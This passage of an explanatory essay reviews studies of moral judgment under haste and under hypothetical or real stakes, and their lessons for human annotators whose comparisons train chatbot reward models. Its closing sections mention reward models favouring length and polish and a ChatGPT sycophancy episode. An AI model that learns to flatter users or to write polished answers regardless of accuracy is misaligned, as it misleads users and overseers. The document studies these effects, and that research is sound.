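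People may have stuck to their first answer partly to seem consistent, which would make deliberation look less important than it is. The sacrifice in these dilemmas also seems to have been easy to accept. Participants accepted it 85% of the time after thinking, whereas fewer than half of the answers in Tinghög and colleagues' experiment were utilitarian. Dilemmas with stronger conflicts might produce more changes of mind.

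### Combining the studies

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) is a meta-analysis of this research that combines the results of 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used four methods to encourage or limit careful thought: time limits and delays, cognitive load, tiring people out beforehand, and instructions or exercises meant to put people in a reflective or intuitive frame of mind.

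The combined effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene's theory predicts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. If half of people would accept a sacrifice when hurried, an effect of this size would mean that about 52% or 53% would accept it with time to think.

Even that may be too high, because small studies with results against the theory seem to be missing from the published literature. Small studies are imprecise, so some should overestimate the effect and others underestimate it, but Rehren found almost none with strongly negative results. One common correction, which estimates the missing results and adds them in, changed the combined effect to −0.02. Another gave −0.11, though it tends to overcorrect.

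Defenders of the theory could reply that many of the studies failed to change how people thought. Almost half of the results came from studies that didn't check whether they had. In studies where a check confirmed the change, the effect was 0.11 and statistically significant. But that figure doesn't correct for missing studies, and it wasn't significantly different from the effect in the other studies. Greene's group has also argued that only personal dilemmas like the footbridge are a proper test. In studies that used only these, the effect was 0.03.

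Haste may still affect answers to particular dilemmas, even though its average effect is near zero. Rehren's analysis covers 109 results, some of them from the same study. About 81% of the variation among them reflected differences between results from the same study, beyond what chance would produce, and only about 2% reflected differences between studies. Haste could therefore have sizeable effects in different directions that mostly cancel out, as in Tinghög and colleagues' four dilemmas. Sorting the dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones doesn't explain the variation, so it is hard to predict which way haste will push answers to a new dilemma.

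*The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (Capraro, 2024), a broader review that covers cooperation, altruism and honesty as well as moral dilemmas, concluded instead that intuition leads people to avoid being harmed and to avoid harming others. Reluctance to harm others should make hurried people less willing to sacrifice someone, as Greene predicts. The two reviews may disagree partly because they accepted different studies. For moral dilemmas, Rehren's corrected estimates are a good reason to doubt that time pressure has a general effect in either direction.

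Rehren's review included only studies that asked for a moral judgment, such as whether an act is wrong or permissible. It left out studies that asked people what they would do ("Would you push the button?") or which outcome they would prefer. Annotators comparing chatbot answers are usually asked which one they prefer, so this review, the most thorough summary of the evidence on time pressure, doesn't cover the kind of question they answer.

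### Cooperation and the missed deadline

Research on haste and generosity shows that a deadline can easily produce a misleading result. In an experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), groups of four people each received some money and decided how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a contributor got back only 50 cents of each dollar, although everyone would be better off if they all contributed everything. Some participants had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Those who decided quickly gave more, which the researchers took as a sign that people are intuitively cooperative and become more selfish when they reflect.

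However, the researchers had excluded about half of the participants under time pressure for missing the deadline. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories, following a plan agreed in advance. This time, 65.9% of those under time pressure missed the 10-second deadline. The table shows how much more people gave under time pressure, in percentage points of the maximum contribution. Its last row comes from a 2016 meta-analysis by Rand, which Bouwmeester and colleagues cite.

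| | Including everyone | Only people who kept to the time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 8.6 | 15.3 |
| Replication in 21 laboratories | −0.4 | 10.4 |
| Rand's meta-analysis of time-pressure studies | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Excluding people who miss the deadline can make time pressure seem to change contributions when it doesn't. Suppose half of all participants decide quickly and give 70% of their money, and the other half decide slowly and give 50%. If the deadline changes nobody's contribution, the average is 60% both with and without time pressure. If the researchers then exclude the slow deciders from the time-pressure group, its average rises to 70%. The 10-point difference between the groups comes entirely from the exclusion. Earlier studies had found that faster deciders did tend to give more.

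Including everyone also has a drawback, because people who never felt the pressure dilute any real effect. But dilution can't easily explain the replication's result. If the deadline had raised contributions by 10.4 points among the 34.1% who met it and had not affected anyone else, the overall average would have risen by about 3.5 points, which is above the replication's confidence interval of −2.6 to 1.9.

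A better solution is to make sure that people meet the deadline. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) let 935 people practise with the on-screen slider first, and paid them nothing further for the task if they broke the time limit. Most people kept to the limits, and those under time pressure contributed more. A later experiment, reported in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, tested nearly 1,400 people. Most again kept to the limits, including 93.6% of those given a 10-second deadline, but the experiment found no effect of time pressure. People gave 6.31 of ten tokens under time pressure and 6.43 after a delay.

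The effect of time pressure may also depend on how the game is described. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014) found that time pressure made people more cooperative when the game was described as a competition, but not when it had its usual description. Tinghög and colleagues also asked people to choose between keeping a small sum and giving it to charity. They found no clear difference between decisions made under time pressure, of which 44.1% were generous, and those made after a delay, of which 46.3% were.

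If a developer discards annotators' slowest or fastest answers, the remaining answers come from a different mix of people. Comparing quick and slow answers in an existing dataset has the same problem, because the annotators chose their own speed. To measure the effect of time pressure, a developer would have to assign time limits at random and include everyone in the analysis.

### Time to think and time to read

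In most of these experiments, the deadline shortened the time people had to weigh a problem they had already read. Suter and Hertwig's students spent about 27 seconds reading each dilemma before the 8-second limit began. In the cooperation experiments, participants read the rules at their own pace.

*Rethinking spontaneous giving* criticises the usual way of testing cooperation under time pressure because people can think about the decision while they are still on the instruction screen. Its experiment put the instructions and the decision on the same screen, so reading counted towards the time limit. Cooperation fell under this extreme time pressure. One possible explanation is that people's first impulse is selfish, but some participants may also have decided before they understood the game. Even in the replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues, where nobody had to rush the instructions,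 35.9% of participants couldn't correctly say which contribution was best for themselves and which was best for the group.

Comparing two chatbot answers is more like this second kind of task. The annotator has to judge while reading, because most of the evidence is in the text. An annotator who reads 240 words a minute needs two minutes to read two 240-word answers, which is how long the careful annotator spent in the earlier example about payment. The skimmer spent 40 seconds, enough to read a third of the text. If one answer contains a false sentence that could be anywhere in it, the skimmer has about a one in three chance of seeing the sentence, and still has to recognise that it is false. In the drift-diffusion model, the sentence contributes no drift until the annotator reads it.

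Tinghög and colleagues' 35-second limit seems to have included reading time, since each dilemma had its own screen. But the dilemmas were only about 100 words long, so most people could have read one and still had a few seconds to decide. The same limit would be too short for reading and comparing two long answers about tax law.

The effects of haste are also less likely to cancel out when people compare chatbot answers than when they judge moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, haste seems to make people more willing to sacrifice someone in some cases and less willing in others, so the average effect stays near zero. In chatbot answers, length, layout and a confident tone are almost always visible immediately, while accuracy and omissions almost always take work to assess. Annotators in a hurry will therefore tend to give too much weight to the same few features each time, and a reward model can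 learn to favour them. The jellybean question is a closer parallel to this task than the trolley problem, because it has a right answer and a misleading feature that people notice first.

Haste does less harm when the features people notice first are a good guide to the rest. If polished answers are usually the accurate ones, an annotator who judges by polish will usually be right. Polish would become a less reliable guide if training on such judgments taught a chatbot to write polished answers regardless of accuracy.

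Studies that limit how long people can spend evaluating chatbot answers are more direct evidence than any trolley dilemma. But people may not use the extra time when a limit is removed. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, participants without a time limit were told to take their time and deliberate carefully before deciding whether to cooperate with a partner, yet half of them decided within 3.6 seconds. Among participants with a five-second limit, 92% never exceeded it, so the limit may have made little difference for many people. An annotator with unlimited time may also click after reading two lines, especially if each comparison pays the same.

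## Judgments when nothing follows from them

An annotator who picks the worse of two chatbot answers usually loses nothing. A visitor to the Moral Machine can choose to sacrifice a pedestrian without hurting anyone. People might choose differently if their answers had consequences.

An answer can have three kinds of stake. The chooser may lose something, such as money, someone else may be harmed, or the answer may influence a policy, such as a tax or the rules a chatbot follows. Each can be present without the others. A juror can change a defendant's life without losing anything. Someone who buys a coffee pays for it but hardly affects anyone else. An annotator's click slightly influences how a chatbot treats its users, but the annotator may never use that chatbot and is unlikely to find out what difference the click made.

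### Keeping money or sparing someone pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) studied choices that cost the chooser money and affected someone else. They gave each of 20 participants £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. Participants met the other volunteer, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and saw the volunteer's hand react on video after each decision. The volunteer was in fact working with the researchers, who had recorded the videos in advance.

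Participants kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the situation, said they would keep £1.53 on average. When the researchers described the task to 88 others, 74% expected the opposite, that people would be kinder when the shocks were real.

The groups were small, but a gap of £11 is far too large to put down to chance. The bigger problem is that the two groups did different tasks. People who read the description had to say whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money. The mean and spread of their answers match what would happen if two of the 26 kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing. People who faced the real task made 20 separate decisions and could compromise on each, perhaps by paying 40p for a weaker shock. Anyone who wanted to compromise in the imagined version had no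 obvious way to say so. Some of the gap may come from the choices on offer, a problem shared by the Moral Machine, which had no option to treat people equally.

FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study helps to separate the stakes from the setting. It used three more versions of the task, all of them imaginary:

- 63 people read a longer and more detailed description.
- 18 people worked through the 20 decisions on a computer.
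- 15 people also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, so that their session matched the real one except that the money and shocks were imaginary and a blank screen replaced the video.

People kept more money each time the task was made more like the real one. The last group kept about as much as the people deciding about real money (p = 0.91). A comparison of 15 people with 20 could easily miss a difference of £2 or £3, but most of the original £11 gap had closed, even though nobody in the last group could gain any money or believed that anyone would be hurt.

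FeldmanHall and colleagues' explanation is that a bare description leaves people to imagine the situation for themselves, and they fall back on the most obvious principle, not hurting others. A simpler reason may also help explain why meeting the volunteer and feeling a shock made people keep more, rather than making them more sympathetic as one might expect. The sample shock was mild, and participants in the real task rated it 3.25 on average on a pain scale from 1 to 10. People who had only read about "painful" shocks may have imagined something much worse, in which case they were answering a different question.

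### Five mice or one

The shock experiment put the chooser's money at stake, so it can't show how people choose when their choice affects others but costs them nothing. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment with no money at stake. In it, 208 students first answered ten hypothetical trolley-style dilemmas online. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and made a choice that seemed real. Each saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

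Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 66% said they would, whereas 84% of the students in the laboratory pressed it. The share who refused to redirect the shock was about half as large when the mice were in the room (16% against 34%).

Some students suspected a trick. In the debriefing, they said on average that they had been 55% sure no shock would come. But only 12 said they had been certain, and most students reported feeling very uncomfortable. Removing the most sceptical students didn't change the results. The groups also differed in ways other than belief. Students in the laboratory had a countdown running and an experimenter standing behind them, while the others only read about the countdown. Pressing the button may also have appealed simply as a way of doing something. Quinlan and Cohen criticise this study and others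 because researchers habitually classify "do something" as the utilitarian answer and so assume the theory they are meant to be testing.

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether students' answers to the online dilemmas predicted what they would do. Among students who imagined the mice, those more willing to accept sacrifices online were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). Among students who faced the mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to imaginary dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

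The online answers did predict how students felt about what they had done. Students who had been more willing to accept sacrifices reported less doubt about their decision and less discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

### The argument over prediction

In a commentary on the study, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that finding one relationship significant and the other not significant doesn't show that the two differ. When they tested the difference directly, it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.32), though the test had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They did not dispute that students pressed the button more often when the mice were real.

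In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their study was too small to settle whether online answers predicted imagined choices better than real ones. But they defended their finding of no detectable link between online answers and choices about real mice. If online answers had predicted real choices as well as they predicted imagined ones, a sample of that size would have had a 97% chance of detecting the link.

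Plunkett and Greene (2019) thought the researchers had overlooked evidence of a link. For each online dilemma, students had rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone and how appropriate it was to refuse. Since the choice in the laboratory was between the two, Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. The difference came close to significantly predicting what students did (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets objected that subtraction loses information, because a student who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as one who finds neither appropriate. Their own analysis had included both ratings. Even on Plunkett and Greene's figures, the evidence is about equally compatible with a weak link and with none.

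A weak link is what one should expect from a single choice. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes the evidence that imaginary answers predict real behaviour as "rather mixed", and notes that many studies observed each person's behaviour only once. A single observation contains a lot of random error, which hides part of any relationship. The standard formula is:

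observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

The reliability of the ten online dilemmas was 0.86. If the reliability of one choice about mice were only 0.4, and the true correlation between a student's principles and behaviour were 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.29. Bostyn and Roets calculated that the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as low as about 0.15, so it would probably have detected one of 0.29. Random error could have masked a modest link, but probably not a strong one.

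Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley problems were never meant to predict behaviour. Psychologists use them to study why the same person approves of diverting a trolley but not of pushing a man in front of it. They compared complaining that the answers don't predict behaviour to criticising a visual illusion for failing to measure people's eyesight. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the answers as a forecast.

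### Lost meals, lost bonuses and a virtual bridge

Real consequences don't always make people more willing to sacrifice one for many. In Colman, Gold and Pulford's *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, another commentary on the mouse study, the researchers drew attention to an experiment of their own from 2014. It concerned meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Unless the participant clicked a switch, five children would lose a meal already set aside for them. Clicking it meant that one other child lost a meal instead. People were less likely to click when the meals were real:

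| | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| The same choice about meals (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets replied that losing a donated meal isn't like being hurt. The children would have had no extra meals without the experiment, they were on another continent, and the loss was weeks away. Any of these differences could matter, as could the difference between mice and children. The meal experiment didn't deceive its participants. Colman and colleagues objected to deception because people who have been deceived once become suspicious of later experiments.

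The two results rule out a simple correction. A researcher who had seen only the mouse study might add 18 percentage points to the share of people favouring sacrifice in every imaginary dilemma, but for the meals, that would produce a larger error than making no correction.

In later work with the same meals, Colman and colleagues found that judging an action also differs from taking it. More people thought it permissible to click a switch than to drag a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. But people who had to act did not clearly distinguish between the two. An annotator who marks an answer as unacceptable may similarly be describing a rule rather than predicting what they would do.

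Dickinson (2026) found in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* that answers to hypothetical questions can have some predictive value years later. He recruited 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley questions four or five years earlier. This time the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses but not the decision-maker's own. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every scenario where the numbers differed.

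In half of those scenarios, only one track had bonuses, so saving them required no sacrifice, and failing to save them probably meant carelessness or spite. When Dickinson counted only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks, the advantage fell to 7 points and was not significant on the usual two-sided test. The stakes were also tiny, and losing a dollar may not trouble people enough to test a principle.

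Virtual reality makes a choice vivid even though it has no real consequences. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) put 20 people on a virtual footbridge behind a large man, with a trolley heading for five others who shouted for help. Seventy percent pushed the man, using a joystick. Of 20 people who read the same dilemma, 20% called pushing him acceptable and 10% said they would do it. A follow-up with 62 people found a similar gap.

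Nobody was in danger in either version, so the difference can't come from real consequences. A voice in the virtual scene could explain some of it, because it suggested pushing the man and told participants that if they were going to do it, they should do it now. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, found that people usually accept more sacrifices in virtual reality than on paper, but that the size of the difference varies widely. In a footbridge study with 107 people, 43% accepted the sacrifice in virtual reality and 31% on paper. In one set of driving dilemmas, the form of presentation hardly mattered.

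### Real shocks to people

*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a real trolley problem. Across two studies, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a real electric shock, painful but safe, or redirect it to a third person. To redirect it, participants had to approach the third person, make eye contact and press a button on their shoulder, as Bostyn describes in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

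Participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted their choices to some extent. The paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's own essay calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the result counts against the strongest reading of the mouse study, that imaginary answers are unrelated to behaviour, but it doesn't make them a good way to predict what a particular person will do.

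After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same people. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. According to Bostyn, participants' first choices did not help predict their second. Two thirds could still have repeated their choice if one option was much more popular. For example, if 79% chose it each time and the two choices were unrelated, 33% of people would switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21).

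In the kidney studies, a changed answer was usually a sign of wavering. Many of these participants had a reason to change theirs, because some people had now been hurt and others had not. Others gave reasons that the usual dilemmas leave out. One thought that the pair at least had each other, while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate.

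A questionnaire that offers only "sacrifice one" and "let two suffer" records none of this. Its results would also be a poor basis for a rule about repeated decisions, such as which patients should wait longest, because people seem to care about who bore the burden last time.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied how choices change when the chooser has to pay for much longer, because governments and companies often ask people what they would pay for something that isn't yet for sale. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people choose when nothing follows and what they choose when the outcome is real. It is often measured by dividing the hypothetical amount by the real one. If people say they would pay $27 and actually pay $20, the ratio is 1.35. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' first study, people said they would give up £18.47 to prevent the shocks and actually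 gave up £7.48, a ratio of about 2.5.

*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that used the same method to measure imaginary and real payments. The median ratio of imaginary to real payments was 1.35, but a few very large ratios pulled the mean up to about 2.6. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) covered a much larger set of studies and also found that people typically overstate what they would pay.

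For ordinary consumer goods, the gap seems to be smaller. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately Measuring Willingness to Pay for Consumer Goods*, analysed 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The overstatement was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. People have much more practice buying toothpaste than buying cleaner rivers, which may be one reason the estimates differ. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that asking people to choose between products overstated their real willingness to pay by more than asking them directly for a price, contrary to what marketing researchers had generally assumed.

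These figures describe how much people would pay in total. To study how people trade one feature against another, researchers use choice experiments. Participants choose repeatedly between products that vary in price and quality, usually with the option of buying nothing. In *Are Choice Experiments Incentive Compatible?*, Lusk and Schroeder (2004) offered people steaks of different qualities. When the choices were imaginary, people overstated how much they would pay for a steak. But the extra amount they would pay for a better steak generally did not differ significantly from what they paid extra when they had to buy one.

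This can happen if imaginary money mostly makes people too ready to say yes. Suppose someone would really pay $8 for an ordinary steak and $10 for a good one, but says $11 and $13 when no payment is required. Both prices are $3 too high, but the difference between them is still $2.

*Hypothetical Bias in Stated Choice Experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies from several fields and found this pattern in many of them. The bias was often negligible in health and common in transport and consumer research, with mixed results in environmental studies. Researchers also defined it in so many ways that their estimates were hard to compare.

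Comparing two chatbot answers is more like choosing between two steaks than deciding whether to buy one, because an annotator who overrates both answers can still pick the better one. But the errors cancel only if they are equally large for both answers, and they won't be if choosing one is more flattering to the annotator. For example, someone who wants to seem serious might always pick the answer with a long list of sources, even if they would skip the list when reading for themselves.

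### When a survey gives people a reason to be truthful

Most public surveys can influence a decision, though they can't charge people for their answers or hurt anyone because of them. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and Informational Properties of Preference Questions*, worked out when this influence gives people a reason to answer truthfully. They start from consequentiality, a respondent's belief that their answer may affect an outcome they care about. If respondents don't believe this, economic theory makes no prediction about their answers, because every answer leaves them equally well off.

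Suppose a city asks residents whether it should clean up a river and add $40 to every household's taxes to pay for it. A resident to whom the clean river is worth v dollars believes that answering yes would raise the chance of the project by a small amount d. The expected gain from answering yes is:

d × (v − 40)

If the river is worth $60 to the resident, the gain is positive and the resident should say yes. If it's worth $25, the gain is negative and the resident should say no. This holds for any d above zero, so even a slight chance of influencing the decision makes the truthful answer the best one.

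Carson, Groves and List (2014) tested this idea in *Consequentiality* by varying the probability that people's votes would be binding. People voted similarly whenever there was some chance of this, but differently when there was none. This suggests that a survey might avoid hypothetical bias without making every answer binding, provided respondents believe what they are told about how their answers will be used.

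The argument depends on several details of the question. If the payment is voluntary, saying yes may encourage the city to launch an appeal, and the resident can decide later to give nothing. Anyone who would like a cleaner river then has a reason to say yes, whatever they would pay. Similarly, saying "I would buy it" about a new product makes it more likely to reach the shops without committing anyone to buy it.

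Adding a third option can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. A resident whose favourite plan has no chance may do better to support their second choice, as voters often do in elections.

Rating scales have a similar weakness. Suppose ten people rate how strongly self-driving cars should favour the young, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average becomes the rule. Nine of them average 50, and the tenth thinks the right answer is 60. If the tenth person answers honestly, the average will be 51. If they answer 100, it will be 55, which is closer to what they want. People therefore have this reason to exaggerate only if they believe their ratings matter.

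A single comparison of two chatbot answers avoids these problems if its only effect is to decide which answer the chatbot gives. But a reward model also learns from each choice how to score other answers. An annotator who finds chatbots too wordy could reject a long answer that is slightly better, hoping to teach the model to be brief. Probably few annotators think this way about anonymous piecework. Members of the public would have a stronger motive to choose strategically if they knew that a consultation would shape a widely used chatbot.

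Even where the theory holds, people have a reason to answer truthfully but very little reason to think about their answers. If the resident who values the river at $60 believes that d is one in 10,000, choosing the right answer is worth a fifth of a cent, which is too little to make anyone read a report on water quality. The resident may read one anyway, out of interest or a sense of duty, but not because of the stake. And a truthful answer may only report a preference the resident formed a moment ago.

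### Whether costless answers are closer to people's principles

There is a strong case for giving more weight to choices with real stakes. Anyone can claim to care about a stranger's pain when they give up nothing by saying so. If they have to give up money to relieve it, their choice shows how much they care compared with the other things they want, and they will eventually face that comparison under a real policy. A city that relies on answers given with nothing at stake may adopt a tax that people resent once they have to pay it. For predicting behaviour, the case is hard to dispute, because a choice observed under real stakes is better evidence of what people will do under the same stakes than a choice they imagined.

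Facing a real choice can also teach people something relevant. Participants in FeldmanHall and colleagues' study learned roughly how much a shock hurt, and those in Bostyn's study saw who had already suffered. Judgments made with that knowledge are better candidates for considered judgments.

But people often behave worse than they think they should. Someone may sincerely believe that cars should protect pedestrians as carefully as passengers, and then buy the car that puts its passengers first. The purchase shows what they want for their own family. It would be strange to conclude that they were wrong about their own view of how cars in general should behave. Courts similarly excuse jurors who stand to gain from a verdict, because a personal stake makes their judgment less trustworthy. On this view, someone who imagines giving up £20 to spare a stranger pain is stating a principle that someone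 who pockets £12.52 fails to live up to.

Fear can have the same effect as greed. The participant who left the shocks to fate may have objected on principle to choosing a victim, or may just have dreaded walking up to one, and the choice would be the same either way.

The mouse study offers a little evidence that people's answers to imaginary dilemmas express their principles. Students' online answers barely predicted whether they pressed the button, but did predict how much they doubted their decision, as we would expect if people felt uneasy about acting against their principles. Another possible explanation is that students who accepted more sacrifices online were less troubled by hurting mice in general, since they also scored slightly lower on concern for others and higher on a measure of psychopathic traits.

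The case for relying on answers given when nothing is at stake also has a weak point. In FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study, people who went through the full procedure with imaginary money kept about as much of it as people with real money. They had nothing to gain, so self-interest can't explain why their choices departed from people's stated principles. They may have been predicting their own behaviour accurately, treating the procedure as a game, or deciding that a mild shock was not worth £1 to prevent. If they had decided that, the people who read the short description just knew less about the shocks and were no closer to a principle.

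Different stakes affect judgments in different ways. Money or danger to the chooser gives them a motive unrelated to the merits of the question. An effect on someone else can make people take a choice seriously without giving them anything to gain, although it can also make them feel dread and want to avoid blame. Influence on a policy is the mildest of the three stakes, because people are judging what should happen to everyone, and their personal interest matters only as far as the policy would affect them. A chatbot developer looking for considered judgments would therefore learn more from people who believe their answers will shape the chatbot than from people who must pay for each answer they prefer.

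Once the money is spent and the shocks are over, researchers could show people both their imagined and real choices, tell them what happened as a result of the real one, and ask which they would defend as a rule for others. Someone who kept most of the £20 might say they had been selfish, which would favour the imagined choice, or that they had overestimated the pain when they first read about it, which would favour the real one.

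## Ratings and user clicks used to train language models

Annotators who compare chatbot answers almost never find out what effects their choices had. Developers instead try to get good judgments through instructions, training, pay and checks. How well this works depends partly on what annotators can notice in the time they have.

### How developers collect labels

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes using human comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. They took three to five seconds per pair. They could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. About an hour of these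 judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

To allow for mistakes, the researchers adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Even a far better clip is then expected to win only 95% of comparisons, so a few stray clicks on obvious pairs don't make the clips' scores closer.

Text takes longer to judge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In an earlier project, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this time the researchers supervised the work closely. During paid training, annotators learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the job only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They earned an hourly wage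 rather than a piece rate.

Annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post would miss. The training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of work, and even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison.

For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2). But the pairs are not independent, because someone who misjudges one answer can get eight of them wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgments, the reward model fitted its training data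 too closely and predicted new choices less well. They then processed all the pairs from a prompt as a group.

Both projects measured how often two people chose the same answer:

| Who judged the same pair | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Summaries: two annotators | 72% |
| Summaries: an annotator and a researcher, on the best-studied subset | 77% |
| Summaries: two researchers, on the same subset | 73% |
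| Summaries: two researchers who had discussed the pair | about 95% |
| InstructGPT: two annotators who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT: two annotators who did not | 77.3% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every annotator sides with the majority with the same probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The InstructGPT annotators' agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that q is about 84%, so about one label in six differs from the majority's choice. Some of this disagreement must come from people answering inconsistently. In the kidney studies, the same person gave different answers to a contested pair 17% to 20% of the time, not far below the 27% rate at which two InstructGPT annotators disagreed.

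Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one annotator. If all comparisons were equally hard and annotators erred independently, the majority vote would have matched 81% of the time. The shortfall may mean that annotators share some errors, or that some pairs are so close that anyone might choose either option. The researchers usually collected only one label per pair because they preferred to cover more pairs.

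They also tested whether discarding weaker data helps, a question Ghafouri and colleagues left open. Discarding it generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still better than no labels, and leaving out the workers who agreed least with others didn't help. This fits the view that, at least for summaries, a hesitant click often reflects a weak preference rather than none.

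### What human labels are for now

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. A model first learned from ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's written rules and liked by users. The weight given to each of these shaped how the model behaved.

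Anthropic's methods have moved in a similar direction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often generate training data from a written specification or constitution, but that human feedback still plays a central role. Programs can check sums and run code, so human labels matter most where no automatic check would reveal an annotator's bad choice.

### What quick comparisons achieved

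In an early study, Stiennon and colleagues had people compare their models' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on human feedback 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, 43% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model over 100 times its size. When the models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information less often on tasks such as summarising a given text, doing so in 21% of its answers compared with 41% for GPT-3.

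Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had simply learned the quirks of the annotators who supplied both its training data and its test results. They hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first. Both groups came from the same two suppliers, so the result is weak evidence of what people in general would prefer.

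Reward models can also learn something about meaning from these comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues altered human-written summaries by swapping who did what to whom. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. The altered summaries were just as fluent and about as long, so a model that had learned to reward only fluency and length would have done little better than chance.

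For many tasks, a couple of minutes is enough to tell which of two answers is better. One answer might ignore the instruction, for example, or one summary might leave out the main event. The choice is harder when the worse answer looks better.

### Length, layout and confidence

Reward models trained on human ratings can favor longer answers more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to make small edits that improved a summary, and then had other people compare the two versions. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Over all edits, people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time and the reward model 82.8%. The reward model had apparently learned that people tend to prefer longer summaries, and favored length even in cases where people would not.

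The models trained on this feedback wrote longer summaries too. Adjusting for length reduced their advantage over human-written summaries by about five percentage points, but people would still have preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Part of that five-point difference may reflect better summaries, because a longer summary can cover more of the story.

Layout raises the same difficulty. Lambert contrasts two answers to someone who wants to sleep better. One is a plain sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other has headings, bold type and numbered lists, and also includes extra advice, such as getting morning light. An annotator who clicks the second might prefer it for the lists or for the extra advice. A developer could find out which by showing annotators the same advice in both layouts.

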